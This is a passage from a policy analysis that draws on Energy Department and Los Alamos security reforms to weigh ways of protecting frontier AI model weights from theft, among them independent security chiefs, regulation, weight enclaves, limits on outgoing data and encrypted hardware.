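Energy Secretary Bill Richardson resisted. The day after the panel's report came out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Appointees Spar Over Nuclear Spying Issue*, Rudman complained that Richardson was "being seduced by his own bureaucracy". Richardson responded by demanding evidence of the weaknesses the panel alleged and calling an independent agency "totally a nonstarter".

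The hearing record, the U.S. Senate's *The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board Report on DOE* (2000), shows a narrower disagreement. Richardson said he accepted 38 of the panel's 43 recommendations and was willing to put some changes into law. But he pointed out that the weapons programme was only about 30% of the department's complex, so the new agency would not cover plutonium at a clean-up site or classified research at a civilian laboratory, which also needed protection. He also thought that a security chief who worked for the head of the weapons programme would be reporting on his own boss. In the past, he said, programme managers who had to choose between spending on the programme and on security had chosen the programme.

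Rudman replied that the department was slow to fix security problems. His staff had counted more than 100 critical reports on its security in 20 years, and fixing a lock on a door that protected nuclear secrets had taken about four years. He added that Richardson would probably leave office within 18 months, and that his successor could reorganise the department again unless a statute prevented it.

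A security chief needs independence from the managers whose work he checks, as Richardson argued. Rudman was also right that a reform which depends on one energetic secretary ends when he leaves office. The law that followed addressed Rudman's concern better than Richardson's.

### The law of October 1999

President Clinton signed the law on 5 October 1999. Its Title 32 gave the NNSA responsibility for nuclear weapons, non-proliferation and naval reactors. The House Armed Services Committee's *Department of Energy National Nuclear Security Administration Implementation Plan* (2000) explains how Title 32 was supposed to clarify who reported to whom. The secretary kept control of the new agency but could delegate it only to the deputy secretary. The NNSA's administrator could set its policies unless the secretary disapproved. NNSA employees and contractors answered to the administrator, or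 to the secretary acting through the administrator, and to nobody else in the department.

Suppose a security specialist at the department's headquarters thought that Los Alamos protected its computers badly. Before the law, the specialist could send the laboratory an instruction, which might contradict one from another office. After it, the specialist had to persuade the secretary, who could direct the administrator, who could direct the laboratory. Specialists could still talk to each other and give advice, but orders had to come through that chain. The law partly addressed Richardson's concern by having the secretary appoint the agency's security and counterintelligence chiefs.

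### Officials with two jobs

The administration began to weaken the arrangement on the day it became law. In his signing statement, Clinton told Richardson to perform the administrator's duties himself until further notice and to assign department officials to hold NNSA posts concurrently. Under the department's January 2000 plan, which followed this instruction, its general counsel and its directors of security and counterintelligence would hold the same posts in the NNSA, and its field office managers would also serve both bodies. People called the practice "dual-hatting".

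Route Fifty's *Hill blasts DOE security* (2000) reported that the department defended the double posts as necessary to run administrative functions. When a House panel asked lawyers at the Congressional Research Service for an opinion, they thought that filling the new agency with the officials it was meant to replace would be "plainly contrary to the letter and intent of the law". A House member complained at a hearing in March 2000 that the practice would perpetuate the old bureaucracy.

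One person can sometimes hold two posts without harm. The head of the naval reactors programme was both a four-star admiral and an Energy Department official, and Rudman wanted to keep that arrangement, which had a good reputation for safety and secrecy. The NNSA's double posts were worse because the law barred one of each official's two employers from giving orders to the other.

Reporting lines through the field offices were also so confused that Livermore's staff could hardly be expected to know who supervised their laboratory. Richardson had told the Senate that all three weapons laboratories now reported to the assistant secretary for defence programmes, but the House Armed Services Committee found that under his reorganisation Livermore reported through an office in Oakland to the department's Office of Science.

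By April 2001, 18 months after the law and about a year after the agency opened, the NNSA had told Congress that it had eliminated dual-hatting.

### Whether the new agency improved security

GAO, which audits the executive branch for Congress, criticised the reorganisation. Its officials recalled in their April 2001 testimony, *Department of Energy*, their earlier concern that the department had simply transferred many of its old shortcomings to the new agency. In December, GAO's *NNSA Management* reported that a new headquarters structure had left the roles of its units unclear and had not dealt with the field offices at all.

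Richardson's successor, Spencer Abraham, asked a commission chaired by John Hamre, a former deputy defence secretary, to examine the laboratories again. In 2002 the Commission on Science and Security, usually called the Hamre commission, found continuing "management dysfunction", with layers of officials that made it hard to say who was accountable. The department had spent much more on security in recent years, but had no systematic way to decide which secrets most needed protection. It still used a labour-intensive, paper-based system and gave computer security too low a priority.

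The commission recommended making each laboratory's director both its chief scientist and its chief security officer, so that the person who wanted the research done would also be responsible for protecting it. It thought it a mistake to give someone else control of a separate security budget. This contradicted Richardson, who feared that managers would always spend security money on their programmes. To address this, the commission proposed rigorous oversight and strict accountability for directors, but it offered little reason to think that directors who had neglected security before would now give it enough money.

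GAO judged that by January 2007 the NNSA had begun to build an effective security organisation at headquarters. But the agency could not show that all its sites were meeting its security objectives. Auditors found weaknesses in physical security at Sandia and two other sites, and in computer security throughout the agency. They blamed inconsistent leadership from headquarters, too few security staff at the sites, poor training and incomplete data. In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee and reached the building that stored highly enriched uranium.

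A panel appointed by Congress then examined the arrangement. *Governance Panel to Congress* (Schneider and Jacobson, 2014) quoted the panel's co-chairman Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin, as saying the "NNSA experiment" had failed. The other co-chairman, Admiral Richard Mies, called the agency's model of governance "fundamentally flawed". The agency's new head, Frank Klotz, said he "categorically rejects" the finding, according to ExchangeMonitor's *New NNSA Admin. Disagrees With Suggestion That Agency is 'Failed Experiment'* (2014). The panel's final report later that year recommended putting the weapons work back under the secretary's direct control, but Congress kept the NNSA.

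There is no good evidence that creating the agency made the laboratories' secrets safer. The agency may have prevented losses that nobody can count, but spending on security rose over the same years, so even a clear improvement would have been hard to credit to the new structure. The record does show that a statute can change reporting lines within months while the same people keep working the same way for years. The critics in 2014 were judging the agency's management as a whole, including costs and delays, so their verdict was only partly a criticism of its security.

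### Penalties for the operator

The government had simpler powers over the contractors. It paid the University of California's costs plus a fee, and could reduce the fee, impose fines or hire another contractor. The university may not have deserved most of the blame. An official involved in the Rudman report told the Los Angeles Times (1999) that federal officials were mainly at fault, and that contractors could run the laboratories well with strong direction.

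Los Alamos halted work in 2004 after a report of missing disks and a laser accident. The NNSA later withheld $5.1 million of the operator's possible $8.7 million fee. This was embarrassing for a public university, but the amount was small beside the laboratory's budget of roughly $2 billion a year, which the government continued to pay in full. The law of October 1999 also allowed civil penalties of up to $100,000 for each violation of the rules on classified information, but it capped a non-profit operator's total for the year at the amount of its fee.

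Losing the contract was a greater threat. The university had run Los Alamos without a competitor since the 1940s. In 2003, before the halt, the department decided to let others bid because it thought the university had not dealt adequately with the laboratory's management problems. The university lost sole control but kept a share of the business. According to GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory*, the consortium that took over in June 2006 consisted of the University of California, Bechtel, BWX Technologies and Washington Group International.

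Incidents continued after the change of operator. Four months later, in October 2006, police found classified documents from Los Alamos in the home of a woman who had worked for a subcontractor. The department later proposed fining the university $3 million and the new consortium $300,000. One case cannot show that the new operator was no better than the old one, especially so soon after the handover, but there is no published series of comparable incidents from before and after 2006 that would show an improvement. Los Alamos was also reducing its stock of disks and tapes in those years, so a fall in the number that went missing might only mean there were fewer to lose.

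Penalties can also discourage people from reporting a loss. A laboratory that is penalised for each missing disk has a reason to search thoroughly before it tells anyone, and perhaps to conclude that the disk never existed. The penalty improves security only if inspectors are likely to find a concealed loss, or if the penalty for concealment is much larger than the penalty for the loss.

### A security chief who can stop work

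A frontier AI developer already has one chief executive and one board, and so much of the central authority that Congress tried to create over the laboratories. It can still have the laboratories' problem on a smaller scale if its research, product and infrastructure teams each control some copies of the weights and nobody can overrule all three.

The laboratories' experience suggests that the heads of research and product should be responsible for security in their own teams and pay for it from their own budgets, as at the satellite agency. A separate security chief should set the rules, check that the teams follow them, and have the power to stop a training run, a transfer of weights or a product launch. Only the chief executive should be able to reverse a decision to stop one of these, and only in writing and with notice to the board. This arrangement meets Richardson's objection, because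 the security chief does not work for the people he inspects, and it follows the Hamre commission in leaving daily responsibility with the people who run the work.

A security chief's power to stop work is only useful if he can use it without losing his job. Suppose he finds, two days before a launch, that contractors can copy model weights from a test server. Closing the server might delay the launch by a week and lose the company customers. A chief executive under pressure from investors may overrule him, and at a private company he has no cabinet secretary or congressional committee to complain to. Telling the board about every such decision helps, but its members have a duty to the same investors, so the arrangement will prevent careless mistakes more reliably than risks that executives take knowingly.

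### RAND's four ways to govern AI security

If the company's managers can't be relied on to put security first, someone outside the company could set rules for them. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines seven American systems for enforcing security standards in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It then outlines three systems for AI developers and a fourth approach that relies on voluntary cooperation.

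| Approach | Authority | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A new act of Congress, with a regulator in the Commerce Department | Inspections, government break-in tests, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | Repair plans, then fines, suspension of training or release, and publicity |
| Authorisation for federal use | Federal purchasing rules | An accredited outside auditor, regular scans and incident reports | Suspension or loss of the right to supply federal agencies |
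| Industry certification | An agreement among the companies that choose to join | An outside auditor, regular scans and incident reports | Loss of the certificate, and publicity |
| Self-regulation with government help | None beyond the company's own decision | None required | None |

Mitch and colleagues expect the first approach to achieve the most security, because it would cover every high-risk developer with or without its consent. It would sort developers by how much computation they used in training. Those in the top group would have to submit a security plan, undergo regular audits and let government specialists try to break in. Any covered developer would have 72 hours to report a serious incident. A developer that failed an inspection would first get a deadline to repair the fault, perhaps 30 days for a critical one.

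The proposed fines are far larger than anything Los Alamos faced. The fine for a critical violation might start at $10 million and grow by $5 million for each day the violation continued, so a company that took 30 more days to correct one would owe $160 million. The regime would cap total fines at a share of revenue, for example 2%, which would be $400 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion. The regulator could also stop a developer from training or releasing a model until it corrected the violation, which might deter a company racing its rivals more than the fine would.

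Even this regime would not require SL5. Its basic rules correspond roughly to SL3, and its stricter ones to SL3 or SL4. The federal purchasing scheme would require SL5, but only for models that handle secret government data, and a company could avoid the requirement by declining that work. RAND's researchers accept that a voluntary scheme must keep its requirements modest or lose members.

The third approach, an industry consortium, would also struggle to enforce its rules. In the industry-led systems that Mitch and colleagues examined, for electricity grids and payment cards, enforcement depended on powers authorised by government. AI companies have no equivalent, so a consortium could do little to a member that ignored its rules except expel it and announce the expulsion. The consortium's advantage is expertise, since engineers who protect model weights every day may choose better measures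 than an official who has never run a large cluster of AI chips. Government rules could encourage companies to satisfy a checklist, and an agency might not hire enough specialists to keep that checklist current.

That objection recalls the laboratories, where inspectors repeatedly reported weaknesses that remained. But the department already had power over the laboratories, because it owned them and paid their operators, and it mostly failed to use that power. An AI regulator would need its own staff, the right to enter without an invitation, and a penalty its officials were willing to impose. It would also need to avoid the department's mistake of letting several offices give the same company different orders.

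### Public ownership and allied partnership

The government could also own the place where the weights are kept. Nevo proposes a government-owned data centre built to SL5 and run by private partners, on the model of the department's national laboratories. The government would begin with a feasibility study and small pilot sites that could run finished models but not train new ones from scratch. The pilots would serve government customers and could hold a model found after training to be too dangerous for an ordinary data centre. A full-scale site would cost tens of billions of dollars. Only vetted people needed to operate it could enter.

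A government-owned data centre run by a private operator would solve two problems that a company can't solve alone. The public would pay for protection that mainly benefits the public, and the government, as owner, could decide who entered the site. Nevo also wants government hackers and spies to attack important AI systems every quarter, which would reveal more than an audit of paperwork. But the nuclear laboratories were also publicly owned and privately operated when they lost control of their files. A government data centre would need a clear chain of command from its first day, and a rule for settling disputes between a developer that wants to use its model and an official who wants to restrict access to it.

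Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that the United States, its allies and the AI companies share a project to train the most advanced models. They would start with a pilot, expand it if it worked, and eventually bring in the remaining private projects. Governments could make access to advanced chips depend on taking part. Concentrating the training at a few sites would make it easier to guard.

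Belfield ranks a purely national project as the most secure, the allied partnership second and private companies last. For feasibility, he ranks private companies first, because their projects already exist, a national project second and the allied partnership last. These rankings are his judgement, and the laboratories give reason to doubt the security ranking, since a national project can have legal authority and strict rules and still ignore both. An allied project would add several governments, each with its own vetting system and officials expecting access. Belfield argues for it mainly on grounds other than security, such as sharing the cost and making rival states less fearful. It would be a slow way to protect weights, and it would risk recreating the confusion that Title 32 was written to end.

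### What binds developers now

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), and no court can enforce it. Earlier that month, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, but either company could withdraw its promise.

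Most of these commitments concern safety, meaning what a model might do or help its users do, rather than protecting its weights from theft. Testing whether a model will help with a biological weapon doesn't show who can copy its weights, and giving an evaluator deep access to the model adds another insider for the security team to watch. Illinois has put audits of AI developers into law, which is firmer than a pledge, but an audit reduces the risk of theft only if the auditor has to test the protection of the weights against a demanding standard.

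Two laws deal with theft more directly. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a company's failure to follow its own published plan. The law sets no minimum level of protection, so a company with a weak plan can comply by following it. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to maintain adequate cybersecurity for the model and the hardware that holds it. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine such a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. The penalty is serious, but "adequate" is open to wide interpretation, and the Commission's inspectors have no experience of defending a data centre against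 a foreign intelligence service.

### What developers could adopt, and how soon

Appointing a single, independent security chief would transfer well to private AI developers. It requires no government power and costs little. A chief executive could announce the change within days and settle the budgets and reporting rules within a few months. The reform's value depends on whether the company complies the first time the security chief makes an expensive decision to stop work. A security chief who can see every copy of the model weights and order copies deleted would also reduce the number of places a thief could steal them from.

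Penalties could work at private AI developers only if a government imposed them. A company cannot usefully fine itself, and nobody can do what the Energy Department could in 2003, which was to give a failing laboratory to a new operator without moving the staff or the secrets. Federal purchasing rules could create a weaker penalty fairly quickly, since agencies could refuse to buy from a developer that failed an audit. A regulator with the power to suspend training would need an act of Congress, then rules, then staff. The NNSA still lacked a clear structure more than two years after the law creating it passed, even though it had inherited thousands of experienced employees. A new AI regulator would probably take at least as long to get organised.

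## Removing portable media and limiting how data can leave

The weapons laboratories had most reason to fear theft by a cleared employee who copied files on to something small and walked out with it, as Wen Ho Lee did with his tapes. Guards and fences do little to stop someone with a badge and a good reason to be at the computer, so the laboratories cut the number of portable copies and the number of places where anyone could make one. An AI developer can treat model weights in the same way, but its copies sit on servers that have to keep running, so its main task is restricting the network rather than locking up disks.

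### Disks, vaults and custodians

"Classified removable electronic media", or CREM, is the official term for disks, tapes and drives that hold secrets and can be taken out of a building. Richardson announced controls on them in May 1999. On 7 July 2004, an inventory at Los Alamos could not account for two classified zip disks, and staff began searching more than 2,000 safes and vaults for them.

Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham responded by stopping work with these media at every department site until the site had new controls. The rules appear in the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Abraham Directs Complex-Wide Stand-Down of Classified Operations* (2004):

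- Each site had to count its accountable media at once and repeat the count every week.
- Staff had to register every item that held data classed as Secret Restricted Data or higher.
- Trained custodians had to keep the items in approved stores that only custodians could enter, and lend them out through a formal checkout.
- An independent team had to confirm that the rules were in effect before work resumed, and only the deputy secretary could grant an exception.

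These rules changed who held the disks. A scientist who keeps a disk in his own safe can take it out whenever he likes without anyone else knowing. If he has to borrow it from a custodian, there is a record of who had it last, and a weekly count limits how long a loss can go unnoticed.

Los Alamos also seems to have had far more disks than it needed. GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005) reports that, according to laboratory officials, the laboratory had destroyed about 15,000 items by March 2005 and gathered the remaining 20,000 into 20 vaults staffed by a limited number of security specialists. It had destroyed about 43% of its stock in roughly eight months. Destroying disks also saves the labour of guarding them, since a weekly count of 20,000 items comes to more than a million checks a year.

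The department also planned to move classified desktop work to computers that have no disk drives and store no files. The files stay on a central server, where administrators can log who opens them, and only a few people can make a portable copy. Of all the measures, this one does the most to stop copying like Lee's, because it removes the equipment he needed. It also increases the risk from the server's administrators, since any one of them can reach all the files.

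### Two hard drives and a box of papers

Two computer hard drives containing nuclear secrets went missing at Los Alamos in 2000 and later turned up. Richardson told a Senate committee on 21 June that there was no evidence of espionage, according to Nextgov's *DOE ignored year-old security report*. But the drives were unencrypted, so anyone who had them for a few hours could have copied them and put them back. Their recovery therefore did not prove that the secrets were safe.

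Richardson announced that the department would encrypt classified information on computer drives and that people or alarms would monitor the vaults at all times. The promise to monitor the vaults suggests that someone could previously have taken a drive out without anyone noticing. Rudman said the department had done nothing about computer security in the year since his panel's report, and he blamed infighting.

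The 2006 case is a better test of the later reforms, because it came after Los Alamos had filled its 20 vaults. The classified material that police found in a private home that October included printed pages and files on flash drives. A weekly count would not have caught either, because it only shows whether registered items are missing. A flash drive bought in a shop isn't registered, and printing a file leaves the original in place. Someone had also plugged a drive into a computer that could read classified files, so at least one port still worked.

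Counting copies therefore works well against carelessness but poorly against deliberate theft, because a thief prefers to make an extra copy, which leaves nothing missing. The vaults protected the copies the laboratory knew about, while people could still use the ports and printers to make others. Nobody can say how much theft the vaults prevented, but the 2006 case gives a developer good reason to start with the machines that can write copies, then deal with its existing copies.

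### Weight enclaves

Engineers make many copies of a model's weights. They save the weights at intervals during training in case a run fails, send them to test servers, and load them on to the computers that answer customers. Each copy could be stolen through any connection, port or administrator's account that lets someone send it elsewhere. A developer can delete most of the saved versions, but it has to keep the working copies.

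The draft SL5 standard deals with this by putting the working copies in weight enclaves, isolated parts of a computer network that hold the weights and let very little data out. Thiergart and colleagues describe these enclaves as sitting inside a larger network that has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. Researchers do most of their work in the larger network. A program goes into an enclave only if it needs to read the weights directly, for instance to train the model, run it or study its internal workings.

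Inside the enclave, the computers run only software that the company has tested and signed with a cryptographic key, so an engineer could not steal the weights by writing and running a copying program. Researchers outside can send the model a question and receive an answer, much as a customer does. Staff may not bring wireless devices into the rooms that hold the equipment, and the draft also bans cameras and microphones there.

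Using two boundaries is more practical than Aschenbrenner's proposal to put the entire research effort behind the strictest controls, because the company can limit the most disruptive rules to a small number of machines. But code still has to enter the enclave and answers still have to leave it, and an attacker might use either route.

### Limiting the rate at which data can leave

Network defenses usually inspect outgoing traffic and block whatever looks suspicious. An attacker can get past them by disguising a model's weights as something else, such as its ordinary answers. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want hardware on the boundary of each enclave that physically cannot pass more than a set amount of outgoing data per second. The limit holds even if an attacker has taken over every computer inside and nobody has noticed.

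The method relies on the weights being much larger than anything that legitimately has to leave. The following example assumes a model of 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, and a thief who can use the entire outgoing connection.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to remove 2 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 1.9 days |
| 10 megabits a second | 18.5 days |
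| 1 megabit a second | 185 days |

A theft could begin and end overnight at the first rate, but at the last it would take half a year, in which time the defenders could find the intruder or the company could replace the model. The slowest connection would still be enough for a lot of research. It could carry 10.8 gigabytes of text a day, or about 2.7 billion tokens at four bytes per token, which is more than any team could read.

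Some research needs more than text, such as recordings of what happens inside the model as it works. Thiergart and colleagues suggest running the programs for this research inside the enclave and letting out only their results. They also suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave, and having the model write a plan for an experiment that less capable models outside can carry out.

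The limit protects less than the table suggests if the thief does not need the full file. Engineers often store weights at lower precision to make a model cheaper to run. A version a quarter of the size would take about 46 days to send at 1 megabit a second, and might work almost as well. The limit also has to apply to all outgoing connections combined, since ten connections at 1 megabit a second let out as much data as one at 10. A patient thief will still eventually get the weights out if nobody monitors the traffic, so the draft also calls for staff to track outgoing data and check it for hidden messages.

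### Why customer service is harder

A public chat service sends out far more data than a research group. Suppose it produces a trillion tokens a day at four bytes each. That is 4 terabytes a day, twice the size of the model. A limit on outgoing data high enough to serve customers would let a thief who controlled the whole connection take the weights in 12 hours. A thief who used only 1% of the connection to avoid notice would need 50 days.

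The company could divide its service into 1,000 groups of servers and limit each group separately. Each would send out 4 gigabytes a day, so a thief who broke into one group would need 500 days to copy the weights, even if he used all of that group's traffic. This is a real improvement if he can break into only one group, but if the same software flaw existed in every group, he could take a different piece of the weights from each and finish in half a day. The company would also have at least 1,000 copies of the weights to guard, whereas the laboratories were trying to have fewer copies of their secrets.

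Thiergart and colleagues avoid the problem by forbidding outside connections, which also prevents anyone from running a public service on the network they describe. They concede that developers will need other controls if a model is not much larger than its outputs. A simple limit on outgoing data therefore suits an unreleased model well, while for a model on sale it supplements traffic monitoring.

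Anthropic announced limits of this kind in May 2025, when it put its ASL-3 standard into effect. It called them preliminary and did not disclose the rate, so outsiders cannot calculate how long a theft would take. There is also no public evidence that the limits have stopped a theft. Such evidence may never appear, because neither the company nor the thief has much reason to publicize a failed attempt.

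### Keeping weights encrypted outside the chip

Richardson's order to encrypt disks protected data only while nobody was using it. A computer has to decrypt data, including model weights, before it can work with it. In an ordinary AI server, the weights pass through a host, the conventional computer that controls the accelerators, which are the specialised chips that run the model. An administrator with full control of the host may be able to copy the weights there.

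Confidential computing moves the decryption into protected hardware, so that the people who run a machine cannot read what it is processing. In the version that Thiergart and colleagues want, the accelerator does this itself:

1. The weights reach the accelerator in encrypted form.
2. The accelerator blocks the host from reading the memory it is about to use.
3. It decrypts the weights with a key stored in a part of the chip that the host can't reach.
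4. It runs the model, using only signed code, and encrypts anything it sends to another accelerator.
5. It encrypts the results that the host will handle, and only then lets the host read the memory again.

The manufacturer also builds an identity key into each chip. The company can check that identity and supply the key that decrypts the weights only to machines that pass. A thief who copied the file from a disk, or tapped a cable between two chips, could not use the data.

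The limit on outgoing data would not protect the decryption key, however. A typical key is 256 bits long and would cross a 1-megabit-per-second connection in less than a thousandth of a second. Someone who had spent months copying out the encrypted weights could then read them all. So encryption adds a second obstacle only if the key cannot leave the hardware. The company also has to guard the system that issues the keys at least as carefully as the weights.

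Current chips fall short of this design. On Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, according to Thiergart and colleagues, memory isolation and code checks depend on a protected area of the host's processor. Commercial manufacturers also exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist, which is a serious gap if the thief is a technician with access to the server. An attacker might also leak the weights by combining several operations that the chip permits individually. Researchers have shown a design in which users don't have to trust the host's processor. Another approach is to run only a few large blocks of code that engineers have checked in advance, both alone and in combination. A developer could do this without waiting for the manufacturers, but the system would be harder to build and change.

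Specialists think this work is important. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 people from industry, government and research to rank possible improvements. Confidential computing ranked fourth for importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights ranked eighth. Neither was in the top six for cost-effectiveness, where cheaper projects such as shared incident-response plans ranked higher. Some of the researchers who ran the survey work for companies that sell AI security services, but those companies' declared interests are mainly in testing, auditing and monitoring, so they give no obvious reason to discount the hardware rankings.

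### Weights in briefcases

Once a company has limited its network connections, it needs another way to move a model. Thiergart and colleagues require encrypted physical media for any transfer too large for an enclave's outgoing connection. The approved method for these transfers is therefore the portable drive, which the laboratories spent years trying to eliminate. This is reasonable because a drive that guards accompany and both sites expect is easier to account for than a fast connection that stays open all year.

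The laboratories never gave up portable media. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* describes a robotic library of magnetic tapes that a reporter saw at Los Alamos in January 2026. The tapes held nuclear data too sensitive for an accessible network. A machine fetched them from behind glass, so staff could use the data without handling the tapes.

The same laboratory has received an AI company's weights by hand. In *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories*, OpenAI announced that it had agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer that the three weapons laboratories share. In May 2025, according to Vox, an OpenAI representative arrived with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of the o3 model. Los Alamos's computers have no connection to the wider internet,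 so the company could not send them online.

Both sides have confirmed the installation. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August 2025 that o3 was running on Venado, which had by then moved to a classified network. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, described the installation at a public event that December (OpenAI, *Using AI to Fast-Track Scientific Breakthroughs*, 2025). Vox is the only source for the briefcases and the guards, and it did not report whether OpenAI had encrypted the drives or who held the keys. Those details matter more than the locks. If the drives were encrypted and the key travelled separately, a thief who seized a briefcase could not have read them. Carrying unencrypted drives would have repeated the mistake of 2000, even with better guards.

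The delivery shows that moving weights by courier is practical when done once per model. It also put another copy of OpenAI's weights in a building the company did not control. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* warns that even isolated weapons networks can suffer cyberattacks, and that as these networks become harder to penetrate, attackers will turn to the laboratories' less secure partners. OpenAI also served the model over the internet, so it was probably the easier target.

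When the Venado supercomputer moved to the secure network, a number of scientific projects lost the use of it. Partly for that reason, Los Alamos planned two new supercomputers, one for weapons research and one for less sensitive work. Few developers could solve the problem by buying another supercomputer, but they might reserve one cluster for their most sensitive models and leave the others open.

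### The cost to training at several sites

Regular exchanges between sites are much harder than a single delivery. When a company trains one model in several data centres, the sites have to keep sharing gradients, the corrections each site calculates for the model's weights. They normally do this many times a day over fast connections. The draft standard confines each weight enclave to one building and forbids direct network connections between enclaves, so the company would have to use drives for any exchange larger than the outgoing limit.

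Thiergart and colleagues accept that this may make training across distant sites infeasible. Their one suggestion, which they call speculative, is for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. The sites might work separately and exchange gradients by courier once a day. A developer with a main site and three others would need six deliveries a day, one to and one from each of the other sites, or about 2,190 a year. Each delivery would give a thief a chance to intercept a drive. The company would also have to register, guard and wipe all the drives, so it would recreate much of the problem that Los Alamos had in 2004.

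The alternative to couriers is to trust a long-distance connection. The draft already allows encrypted links between sites for the less sensitive outer network, if the traffic passes through at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one device does not expose the data. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether such a link could keep out the most capable states. If it could, a developer might connect its enclaves and avoid most courier deliveries. But a fast link would also give an attacker inside one enclave a way to move weights to another.

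A ban on training over a network between sites would burden some developers more than others. A company with one data centre large enough to train its best model would lose little, while one whose chips were spread over several would have to build a larger site, train a smaller model or accept long delays. The ban would therefore favour the first company even if it applied to every developer. Requiring couriers for finished models would be less of a burden, because each site needs only one delivery per version. A regulator could therefore introduce that requirement well before it banned training over a network.

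### How soon a developer could act

Limiting the number of copies of sensitive data and the ways it can leave would also work well at a private developer. The company owns its computers or rents them under contract, so it doesn't need government power to delete a file or close a port. These measures also obstruct the theft itself, no matter which employee or hacker attempts it.

A developer could begin within weeks by finding every copy of its weights, deleting those that nobody needs and letting only a few people export the rest. Closing unused ports and setting a software limit on data leaving the research computers would probably take a few months. Engineers will complain when the limit interrupts their work, and the security chief will need the authority to refuse exceptions, an authority that Abraham reserved for his deputy.

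A full enclave with hardware limits needs new network equipment and often a new building, so a company that starts now should expect to wait a year or more. Suitable chips will take longer, because manufacturers need years to add security features. Thiergart and colleagues advise developers to demand these features while a chip is still being designed, because they cannot influence it afterwards.

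## Halting work until security is fixed

Some security faults are hard to fix while people are using the affected systems. The Department of Energy dealt with this by ordering stand-downs, which halted work until staff had met stated safety or security conditions. A short stand-down in 1999 stopped classified computing at the three weapons laboratories. A much larger one in 2004 stopped nearly all work at Los Alamos, which took ten months to return fully to normal. OpenAI and Anthropic halted parts of their own research in 2026, mostly for days or weeks, and bore the cost themselves.

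### The computer halt of 1999

Richardson suspended all classified computing at the laboratories on 2 April 1999, a few weeks after Los Alamos dismissed Wen Ho Lee. A spokesman quoted in CBS News' *Classified Computers Shut Down* called the suspension part of "an overall initiative to improve cybersecurity". Staff spent two weeks on upgrades and training, according to a department press release archived by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS 1999).

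Richardson decided for himself when the computers could restart. In a statement of 28 April, also in the FAS archive, he said he had lifted the suspension only once he was satisfied that computer security was significantly stronger. In a speech that AIP reproduced, he said he had waited for "real progress", which is a lower standard. Outsiders could not check whether either standard had been met. The Rudman panel's warning about tapes that June showed that the halt had not closed off Lee's method.

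The other stand-downs of 1999 were closer to training courses. The three laboratories held a security programme on 21 and 22 June. Every department site with a national security mission stopped routine work on 3 August for a day of instruction, according to USIS Washington File's *Energy Department "Security Stand-Down" August 3* (1999). Other sites followed later that month. The department's under secretary, Ernest Moniz, defended the staggered dates by saying that one security plan could not suit both weapons research and open academic science.

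### What set off the 2004 halt

During an inventory on 7 July 2004, Los Alamos could not account for two classified disks. On 9 July the laboratory stopped many operations with nuclear materials at its Technical Area 18 site because of a breach of safety rules. On 14 July a laser partially blinded an undergraduate who was not wearing eye protection. The director, Peter Nanos, halted all work with removable media on 15 July and nearly all other work on 16 July.

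Nanos was also reacting to a longer decline. The laboratory had reported 98 safety, security and environmental incidents in the year to June 2004, up from 81 in fiscal year 2002. Laboratory officials told GAO that staff had ignored procedures in both the laser accident and the disk case, and had then tried to cover it up. The laboratory suspended 23 employees, 19 of them over the disks, according to Physics Today's *Los Alamos Halts Work in Wake of Apparent Security Breach* (2004). AIP's *Abraham and Domenici on Los Alamos Investigation* (2004) reported that two senior department officials sent to investigate concluded within days that failure to follow procedures was widespread.

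But nobody had lost any disks. In mid-August, press reports citing an FBI investigation said that staff had mixed up some bar codes and the two disks had never existed. Neither the laboratory nor the FBI would confirm this at the time. Senator Pete Domenici of New Mexico compared the affair to a false positive in a medical test and said it showed that the inventory system needed improving.

Domenici had a point, because a laboratory that cannot tell a missing disk from a mistaken record will probably be slow to notice a real theft. Yet a clerical error had helped to stop nearly the whole laboratory. Before July, the manager of the NNSA's local office and the laboratory's managers had discussed a series of smaller halts at individual facilities but had not agreed on a plan. If Nanos had halted only the work with removable media while staff checked the records, he would have dealt with the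 security alarm at far lower cost, though the accidents would still have needed separate action.

### Sorting the work by risk

On 17 July, managers from the laboratory and the NNSA's local office began sorting the laboratory's work into 384 activities at three levels of risk.

| Risk level | Activities | Typical work | Who had to approve the restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 341 | Administration and unclassified computing | The associate director in charge |
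| 2 | 25 | Light laboratory work and routine industrial tasks | The laboratory's director and the manager of the NNSA's local office |
| 3 | 18 | Nuclear materials and classified removable media | The same two people, after an independent review of the facility; for removable media, the deputy energy secretary as well |

Riskier work also had to meet stricter conditions before it could restart. For level 1 work, each employee had to meet one-on-one with a supervisor, commit to following the safety and security rules, and complete some reading and training. Teams doing level 2 or 3 work had to assess their own operations and list the problems they found. A board of senior laboratory managers and federal officials then checked each assessment and confirmed that the team had fixed its urgent problems.

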